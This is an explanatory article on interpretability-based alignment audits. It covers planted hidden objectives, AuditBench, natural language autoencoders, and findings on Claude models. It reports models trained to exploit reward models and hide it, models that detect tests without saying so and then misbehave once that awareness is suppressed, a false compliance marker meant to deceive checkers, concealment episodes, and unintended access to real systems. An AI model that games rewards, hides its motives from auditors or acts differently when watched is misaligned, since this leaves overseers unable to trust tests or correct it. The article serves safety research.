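Even the strong reading is less ambitious than what Olah described in 2023. He wanted to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie", but called the idea highly speculative. Checking such a claim might require a complete set of the model's features. The 2027 aim covers only "most" problems, so Anthropic could meet it even if a model sometimes lied undetected.

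## How well do the methods find problems planted on purpose?

Nobody knows how many problems a released model has, so researchers measure detection on models they have given a known problem. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to auditors who don't know what the misbehavior is, and check the auditors' answer. This lets them count misses as well as successes, and try different tools on the same model.

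### A model trained to please its graders

The best-known test of this kind is an auditing game from March 2025, run by Anthropic's Alignment Science and Interpretability teams. The planted problem involves the reward model, a separate model that imitates human judgement and scores a chatbot's answers during training. The chatbot learns to give answers that score well, so if the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

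Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains how a "red team" produced such a chatbot. The team invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited mistakes it had not practised on. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the documents said reward models score them highly, so the model had apparently learned to seek high scores in general. It readily admitted this at first, so the researchers also trained it never to admit it.

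Four teams then investigated the model with different levels of access to it, and all but one received a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended period, each team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

Three teams succeeded, and the team without access to the training data failed. The successful teams found the few documents that taught the model about reward models. They could then read the full list in those documents or ask the model for everything it had learned on the subject. Some of their clues came from ordinary conversation. For instance, the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors began its reply with a fake private note, its output sometimes showed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.

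The best team used sparse autoencoders and needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features this activated, and found one whose strongest examples were the incriminating documents. Anthropic's researchers then typed the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found these documents equally well. The autoencoder had therefore added nothing at this step, although it had first seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding.

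Autoencoders did help when the auditor started from the odd behaviour, because they could connect it to its cause and text search could not. A text search for the chocolate omelette recipe returns only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model biases, and turning them on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. Anthropic still concluded that the work didn't show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

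The result of the game itself is very uncertain. Three successes out of four suggest a success rate of 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. To see where the lower limit comes from, suppose each team succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that at least three of four succeed is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

which is 0.025 when p is 0.194. At the other end, the chance that at most three succeed is 1 − p⁴, which is 0.025 when p is 0.9937. The game therefore cannot distinguish a method that usually fails from one that almost always works.

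The result is also weak evidence about the effect of access. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without data. The way the other three teams won is better evidence that data mattered. Narrowing the interval for the success rate to about ten points either side of 75 per cent would take roughly 70 teams, and each team can play only once because afterwards it knows the answer.

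### Replacing the auditors with agents

An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task by itself, can play the game repeatedly without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an investigator agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Ten independent attempts at 13 per cent would include at least one correct answer about 75 per cent of the time, but the extra attempts help only if something can recognise the right answer among them.

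Anthropic tested two other agents on different tasks. One builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already specified, and in 88 per cent of its attempts the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours (confidence interval about 35 to 93 per cent), but a person had to review its many transcripts.

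Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning the original game. But according to a later Anthropic paper, agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, including the planted documents, but failed with one trained on data that left them out. In a real audit, the relevant documents might be too rare for an autoencoder to learn a feature from them, or might not exist. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so its scores there may be too high.

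### Asking questions about activations

With activation oracles, the auditor doesn't have to pick out and interpret features. An oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) demonstrated one on a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which it had to lead the user to the word "tree" without using it. The oracle's answers revealed the game and the word.

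To train an oracle, researchers need activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might take activations from a conversation in which the model was told to discuss quantum mechanics, and train the oracle to name that topic when asked. The auditor's questions, such as whether a model has a hidden goal, usually have no known answers to train on, so the oracle has to generalise. Karvonen and colleagues found that even narrowly trained oracles often generalised well, and that more varied training data helped.

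It is hard to tell what an oracle's answer shows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that alone, a problem called text inversion. The answer may then be right without revealing anything an auditor couldn't have learned by reading the text. The question can also suggest an answer. In Anthropic's later experiments with oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction, and one oracle confidently invented a reason for a model's reply about electronic locks.

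### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench, the benchmark from February 2026, allows a much broader comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each version not to confess to its behaviour, again in two ways, producing 56 models.

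The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor ran 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per set of tools, but these runs covered only 14 behaviours.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The best tools were black-box and used an auxiliary model to write many varied prompts for the target. The most successful had the target continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and with it the agent succeeded in 58 per cent of runs. White-box tools did less well. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, while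 the text-continuation tool reached 86.6 per cent. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with white-box tools than with chat alone.

Some results differed greatly from the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the version trained on documents, with the milder concealment, the agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two black-box tools. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped, but having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

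Sometimes the agent failed to use evidence its tools had given it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Other tools misled the agent. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. A stronger agent might find more with the same tools, so AuditBench measures the tools and the agent together.

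Black-box methods do best when the model's own words reveal the problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how often a model with a planted bias openly used that bias in its written reasoning. This rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of black-box audits, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that varies whether a model explains itself faithfully, misleadingly or not at all, gives every method the same record of questions and answers. When the explanations were faithful, black-box prompting matched or beat all the white-box methods. AuditBench's results on its best-concealed models are not encouraging for white-box tools, although these tools should help most with models that conceal their reasons.

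Anthropic has also tested the behavioural audit it performs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly. If he had known there were three saboteurs, guessing would have given him a one in ten chance of this result.

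Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but its overall report and average scores did not show this. The test was also easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### How natural language autoencoders work

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic presented in May 2026, is the newest of the main tools. Like an activation oracle, it describes activations in words, but nobody has to supply a question or know the right answer during training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One becomes the verbaliser, which turns an activation into a description, and the other becomes the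 reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from the description alone.

The copies need some preparation, because a model that receives an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The main training then repeats these steps:

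1. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, reads a text, and the researchers record one activation, h, from a chosen layer.
2. The verbaliser, V, writes several descriptions of h.
3. The reconstructor, R, turns each description into an activation.
4. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to h.

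The two parts are trained to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

In the earlier example, the activations (1, 0) stand for Texas. If the reconstructor turns the description "Texas" into (0.9, 0.1), the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. If it turns "bread" into (−0.5, 0.87), the squared distance is about 3, so training favours "Texas". But if "Texas, in a letter from 1870" also becomes (0.9, 0.1), it scores as well as "Texas", even if there is no letter in the text. The loss doesn't penalise a false detail unless it makes the reconstruction worse.

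Researchers measure progress by comparing the loss with that of a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than this guess, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after their preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. In principle, the two parts could achieve these scores with a code that people cannot read. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

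NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens takes an impractical amount of compute. An auditor has to choose which parts of a longer transcript to examine.

### How often NLAs find the cause, and how often they are wrong

To test NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model from the 2025 auditing game. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the planted documents, and gave both to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented mistakes in reward models.

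The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reported that agents with an NLA found the cause in 12 per cent of runs without seeing the training data, while agents with chat or sparse autoencoders almost never did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives 12 to 15 per cent with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA therefore raised the success rate at least fourfold on a task for which the 2025 teams had needed training data, but the agent still failed at least 85 per cent of the time.

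The researchers also applied the tools at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not their common cause. The verbaliser began as a copy of the target model, which had been trained on the planted documents, so it might partly be recalling the biases instead of reading them from the activation. Recall would still show the auditor that the model knows about the biases, but it would be weaker evidence that this knowledge caused a particular answer.

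NLAs also improved the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. They did not help when agents could search only the early training data, which contained the planted documents, because agents found these almost immediately by searching for "reward model". NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents listed. They mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed with its cause.

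NLA descriptions often contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had another model check its claims against them. The Decoder reports an accuracy of about 64 per cent for general topics and 24 per cent for specific details such as quotations and numbers. A description of a passage on Korean history, for example, might correctly identify the subject but cite a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The researchers confirm this pattern in their text but show the rates in charts, so the exact figures here are The Decoder's. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

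Those figures apply only to claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody has an equivalent figure for claims about what the model was "thinking", which are the ones an auditor most needs. The researchers put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because checkable claims that recur are more often true. They also found that removing a true claim usually harms reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to verify individual claims.

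Later work supports this caution. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a model had to pick out the true description of an activation from two options. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons where the alternative described a different activation. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true description with one to four claims falsified, it chose correctly only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) questions on similar grounds what a good reconstruction score shows about any single claim in an explanation. Users still treat this score as the main test of an explanation.

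It may be possible to reduce the errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, became substantially more accurate, although applying the same rewards throughout training made them vague. Longer training didn't always help. All the abilities they tested improved early on, but some, such as identifying the period of a historical text, later declined even as reconstruction continued to improve.

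Mossing works at Anthropic and was an author of the original NLA paper, so this is not an independent check. Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models and published an open-source replication of the model from its auditing game, so outsiders can repeat parts of the work. A researcher named Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time, which is some evidence that the idea works outside the company. The 12 to 15 per cent result has no known independent replication.

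The table compares the main tests. The success rates are not a ranking, because the auditors, tasks and scoring rules differ.

| Test | Planted problem | Auditor's access | Success | Best black-box rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing game, 2025 (Anthropic) | Hidden pursuit of high scores | Model, plus training data for three of four teams | 3 of 4 teams | None tested alongside; text search found the key documents equally well |
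| Investigator agent, 2025 (Anthropic) | The same | Chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | 13%, or 42% with combined findings | None in Anthropic's summary |
| AuditBench, models trained on documents with milder concealment (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 14 hidden behaviours | Chat plus one white-box tool | 46.9% on average | 86.6% |
| AuditBench, models trained on conversations with stronger concealment (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 14 hidden behaviours | Chat plus one white-box tool | 3.8 points below chat alone, on average | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |
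| Saboteur test, 2026 (Treutlein and colleagues) | Open sabotage | Automated conversations and a human reviewer | 5 of 5 models classified correctly | The method is itself black-box |
| NLA benchmark, 2026 (Anthropic) | Hidden pursuit of high scores | Chat and an NLA, no training data | 12 to 15% | Less than 3% |

### Do planted problems resemble natural ones?

AuditBench shows that agents' success in finding a planted problem depends heavily on how researchers plant it. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, and in 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, though the 14 planted behaviours were the same. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models, so it isn't clear which figure is more relevant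 to the 2027 aim.

Planted problems are probably often too easy to find. Brief training on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, whereas a problem that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse. In the 2025 game, a few documents explained everything, and Anthropic warns against expecting this in real life. But planted problems can also be unusually hard to find, because researchers train these models not to confess, while a natural fault may be visible to anyone who talks to the model for long enough.

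In most of these tests, the auditor is also told that something is wrong, so they don't measure false alarms. The saboteur test is an exception, and the auditor gave each of the two harmless models a less than 50 per cent chance of being a saboteur. With only two models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 84 per cent, based on the same kind of interval as before. Treutlein and colleagues suggest making the test more realistic by using saboteurs that work subtly, hide their intentions, or can tell when they are being audited.

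The most direct test of whether the results carry over to behaviours that nobody planted is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real user prompts, and edited the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. They could therefore measure whether an edit mattered, even though they had not created the behaviour.

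They then asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit would change a behaviour. The agent could read the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions on either model tested. The result was the same with agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tools provided relevant information, but they misled the agent about as often as they helped. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. This is a serious reason for caution about applying results from planted problems to ordinary models, especially since three of the four researchers work at Anthropic and the fourth was in its fellowship programme. However, the agent had to predict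 the effect of a change rather than discover a hidden problem, and the researchers didn't let it steer the model or test edited prompts, both of which a real auditor could do.

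## What have the methods found in Claude models?

In 2025, Anthropic began examining models' internal workings as part of its pre-release audits, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It believed this was the first such investigation of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). In the cases Anthropic has described since, these white-box methods have mostly helped explain behaviour that auditors had already noticed. The most important finding from these methods is that Claude models sometimes recognise that they are being tested without stating this in their output.

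### Sonnet 4.5 and the scenarios that looked fake

Ordinary tests had already raised this worry. During training, Sonnet 4.5 increasingly said that it seemed to be in a test, and models that say this rarely go on to do anything harmful. Setting those transcripts aside and judging the model on the rest would work only if it always mentioned when it suspected a test, so the researchers looked for signs of suspicion in its activations.

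The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot of the model (a copy from partway through training) and used it to compare an early snapshot with the finished model. They ran both versions on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example with a chance to blackmail somebody. Several of the ten features whose activity had increased most related to fake or fictional content. One responded to false statements and made-up terms, and made words such as "fake" and "suspicious" more likely in the output. Another responded to machine-generated text and made "lorem" more likely, which is the start of the mock Latin that designers use as filler. In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features on the prompt alone, so those measurements couldn't simply have reflected the model's own remarks about a test. On ordinary documents, very little had changed.

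The researchers had to find the pattern themselves, by picking out four features that seemed relevant. The same top-ten lists also included features for C# code, sexual role-play and the colons after field names in a data format, so the lists alone are weak evidence that the four features mattered.

The researchers also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Before a model outputs probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. For each token, they computed

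amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

where the number α sets the amount of exaggeration. If a token scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, and α is 1, its amplified score is 4. The amplified model announced more often that it was in a test, and it often did so earlier. In one scenario it identified the test although the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one.

The researchers steered the model away from awareness to find out whether awareness affected its behaviour. They chose 14 directions, ten from autoencoder features and four from pairs of prompts. For one pair, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then pushed the model's activations the opposite way at every token, which should make a scenario seem more real to it.

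| Test | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios with a temptation | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first test, all 14 directions made the model say less often that it was being tested, but only some led to misconduct. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random features at the same strength. These reduced such statements less and led to no misconduct, which is evidence that the misconduct wasn't just a side effect of disturbing the model.

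The highest rate of misconduct among the 14 results was 8 to 9 per cent. With 100 scenarios, a rate of 9 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 16 per cent. Anthropic emphasised that Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11 per cent of the time on the same scenarios without steering, but 100 scenarios are too few to distinguish 9 per cent from 11. The gap is more convincing for research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40 per cent of the time. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the steering and in some cases did worse than Sonnet 4.

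In one scenario, the model is an AI assistant that has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to reveal this, and the model has a chance to delete the evidence. Sonnet 4.5 emphatically refused to delete it and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction for "undergoing testing", the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unstated awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when unsteered models misbehave, so the steering may have partly impaired its thinking.

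The researchers found a similar effect in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. One scenario put the model in charge of mining equipment that occasionally poisoned the water of three villages. The model normally identified this as a test and declined to take part. When the researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it kept maximising production after learning that villagers were falling ill.

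To check whether the same features matter when nobody steers the model, the researchers collected ten responses from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 invented scenarios. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the strength of the features predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance, so the four features account for at most a small part of the model's good behaviour.

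Anthropic found no evidence of strategic deception and suspects instead that recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. When the researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue harmful goals of its own. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes the results less favourably, as a model learning to recognise a set-up and avoid what safety researchers dislike. The experiments don't settle which account is right, and under either one the tests may make the model look safer than it is. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

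Training may not have made the model better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at this when asked directly. Anthropic thinks the ability may have existed early on and that training made it more prominent. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude, but they can train other models to act differently in tests and study those, as Hua has done.

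Anthropic's main conclusion was that it needed more realistic tests. Even if researchers know exactly what happens inside a model that recognizes a scenario as a test, they can't tell from this how it would act in a situation it believed was real. The company also recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing before release.

With the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic acted on the worry without waiting for internal evidence. It withheld the full results of three families of scenarios, about blackmail, attempted murder and framing somebody for a financial crime. The blogger Willison quotes the company's explanation that Haiku had often written that it was in a test and that, because the scenarios were so similar, the company expected it to suspect this even when it didn't mention it. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic again used steering to study test awareness. It also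 used interpretability to investigate deception by omission, in which a model misleads people by leaving something out.

### What Opus 4.6 recognised without saying so

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words but often get the details wrong, offered a more direct way to look for signs that a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic used them in its 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and gave ethical reasons without mentioning a test, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

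Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured how common this was. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and had another model judge whether the description referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. They applied this method to 16 evaluations (seven of alignment and nine of capability) and to samples of real use.

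According to The Decoder, in ten of the 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts were counted as showing that the model was aware of being tested, while the rate of stated awareness stayed near zero in most. The blog monkfrom.earth puts the rate of awareness at 26 per cent for SWE-bench, a collection of software problems, and less than 1 per cent for real conversations on claude.ai.

A rule that needs only one positive out of 50 can easily produce false ones. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one description in 1,000, independently of the others. It would then flag

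1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent

of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing, which is almost the 5 per cent used as the threshold here. The low rate in real conversations is therefore important. To stay below 1 per cent there, the judge can wrongly flag no more than about one description in 5,000. But it may make more mistakes on benchmark problems, which look quite different from ordinary conversations. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 per cent of them. That is reassuring, but 186 descriptions are far too few to establish such a low error rate.

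The researchers found it hard to separate descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe the format of a task. They counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Recognising the source of a programming problem is less of a safety concern than suspecting a test of one's honesty, so the readings from alignment scenarios, such as the one about Kyle, matter more.

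Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed when they made the belief more or less likely. The NLA's readings indicated awareness more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers rewrote scenarios to be more realistic. Steering also shifted the readings in the expected direction. These results held even for transcripts in which the model said almost nothing about a test. The readings are therefore reasonably good evidence about differences between groups of transcripts, but weaker evidence about any one transcript. By themselves, they don't show that awareness changed what Opus 4.6 did.

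### Why Opus 4.6 answered in Russian

Early snapshots of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language, and the cause was unclear. In one transcript, a user in distress mentioned vodka and received a reply in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to cause the switch. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

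They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions repeatedly named the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and rarely named other foreign languages. The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language.

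This suggested that someone might have translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs does better if it searches an English message for hints of the writer's "real" language. The researchers later found training data like this, which gave Anthropic a specific problem to fix.

This case is more convincing than the readings of evaluation awareness because people can check the training data without trusting the NLA. The researchers also predicted the fault before they found it, which would be quite a coincidence if the NLA had invented its descriptions. But an engineer might have guessed the fault from the replies alone, so it is hard to tell how much the NLA contributed. Removing the faulty pairs and retraining would better test whether they caused the replies.

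The same audit included a case that looked like deception. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had disagreed. The researchers had already seen this kind of behaviour in automated conversations and wanted to know whether the model had planned to mislead the user.

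According to the NLA, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive. They checked the first part of this with a graph of the model's features. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. The model still didn't tell the user about the discrepancy, but overconfidence in its own arithmetic needs a different remedy from an intent to lie.

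### Mythos Preview's false marker

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview produced clearer evidence of intent to mislead. During training, the model was told not to use macros, which are small programs that automate steps, for a task. It used one anyway and defined a variable at the top of its script indicating that it had not. Its written reasoning didn't mention anyone who might check the work. According to The Decoder, the NLA described the variable as a "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers" and as a trick to hide the script's purpose from automated checks.

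An attentive reader could have caught the false statement in the script without any interpretability tool. The NLA's descriptions added a possible motive. A false variable might be left over from a first draft that had no macro. A user would want to know about that too, but it would be a mistake rather than a trick. The Decoder treats the motive as established and calls the marker a deliberate attempt to deceive the suspected grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say only that the descriptions suggest this, which is the better reading because some of the NLA's descriptions are false.

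The researchers investigated the same kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 with a small experiment. They asked the model for a random odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula and almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, then used the NLA's second half to turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations at a single token made it give odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction.

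This is good evidence that the descriptions can capture something that affects a model's choices. It makes the reading of Mythos Preview more plausible, but it comes from a different model and a much simpler task. Steering with edited descriptions is also unreliable. When the researchers tried to change the planned rhyme in a couplet this way, they succeeded about half the time.

Anthropic also applied sparse autoencoders to Mythos Preview. The blogger hugobowne lists some of the resulting features in *White-Box Interpretability*, with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find which features mattered for a given output, the researchers estimated how strongly each one influenced it. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, earlier versions of the model had tried to cover up something they had done. Rathod (2026) reports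 that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes.

Here too, researchers needed the episodes before they could examine the activations. The features make an innocent explanation less likely, because the model apparently represented its actions as concealment while it carried them out. They provide less evidence about how often a model would do this in untested situations.

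Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the Mythos Preview system card, describes the company's white-box work on recent models as reassuring but limited in amount. It judges the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, broadly shares Anthropic's view of the model, but with less confidence. He thinks a severe problem would be hard to hide from so many different tests, yet a model that settled on a fairly simple strategy during training could still pass them all. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, who says interpretability cannot decode a model's preferences even at the level of a thermostat. The findings from Mythos Preview don't contradict this, because they cover what the model was representing during particular actions and fall far short of a general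 account of its preferences.

### The models after Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.7 followed in the same month, April 2026, as white-box work was becoming routine. The Opus 4.7 audit reportedly produced a stronger version of the Sonnet 4.5 result. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of being in a test, its deceptive behaviour increased more than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called this moderately concerning.

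Anthropic also reports evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5. The model said significantly more often than earlier models that it was in a test, and its internal representations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour, but the company wants to watch the trend. Ordinary tests were enough to detect the increase in stated awareness, but the internal evidence suggests that removing the scenarios in which the model mentions a test would not eliminate evaluation awareness.

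Anthropic's summary conclusions about later models are more general. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". In September, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards, according to their *System Card* (2026). On the product page for a successor, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic says that it tests its models extensively and refers readers to the system card for details. Such conclusions combine the results of many methods, so they don't establish what white-box work found in these models, or in Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

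### Investigating incidents after the fact

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to systems belonging to three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player tries to find information hidden on another machine. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

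Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs, about three months after the first incident. Six of the runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. An audit of the activations from a few hundred transcripts would probably not have included any of the six.

Anthropic used interpretability later in the investigation, when it tried to explain what the models had done. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company's September assessment covered four incidents and seven runs, including one with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. For the assessment, Anthropic resampled the transcripts, running a model again from some point in the record to see whether it made the same choice. It also probed the models outside the context of the incidents and analysed their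 activations.

The activations are relevant because the incidents should be judged differently depending on what the models believed. If a model believed its instructions, which said it was attacking a made-up company in a simulation, the main fault lay in the set-up. Carrying on after realising that the systems were real would be a serious alignment failure. The written reasoning may not show which happened, since Claude models have sometimes recognised their situation without saying so. Internal evidence can support one explanation over the other, but it cannot establish with certainty what a model believed, and it did not help discover the incidents.

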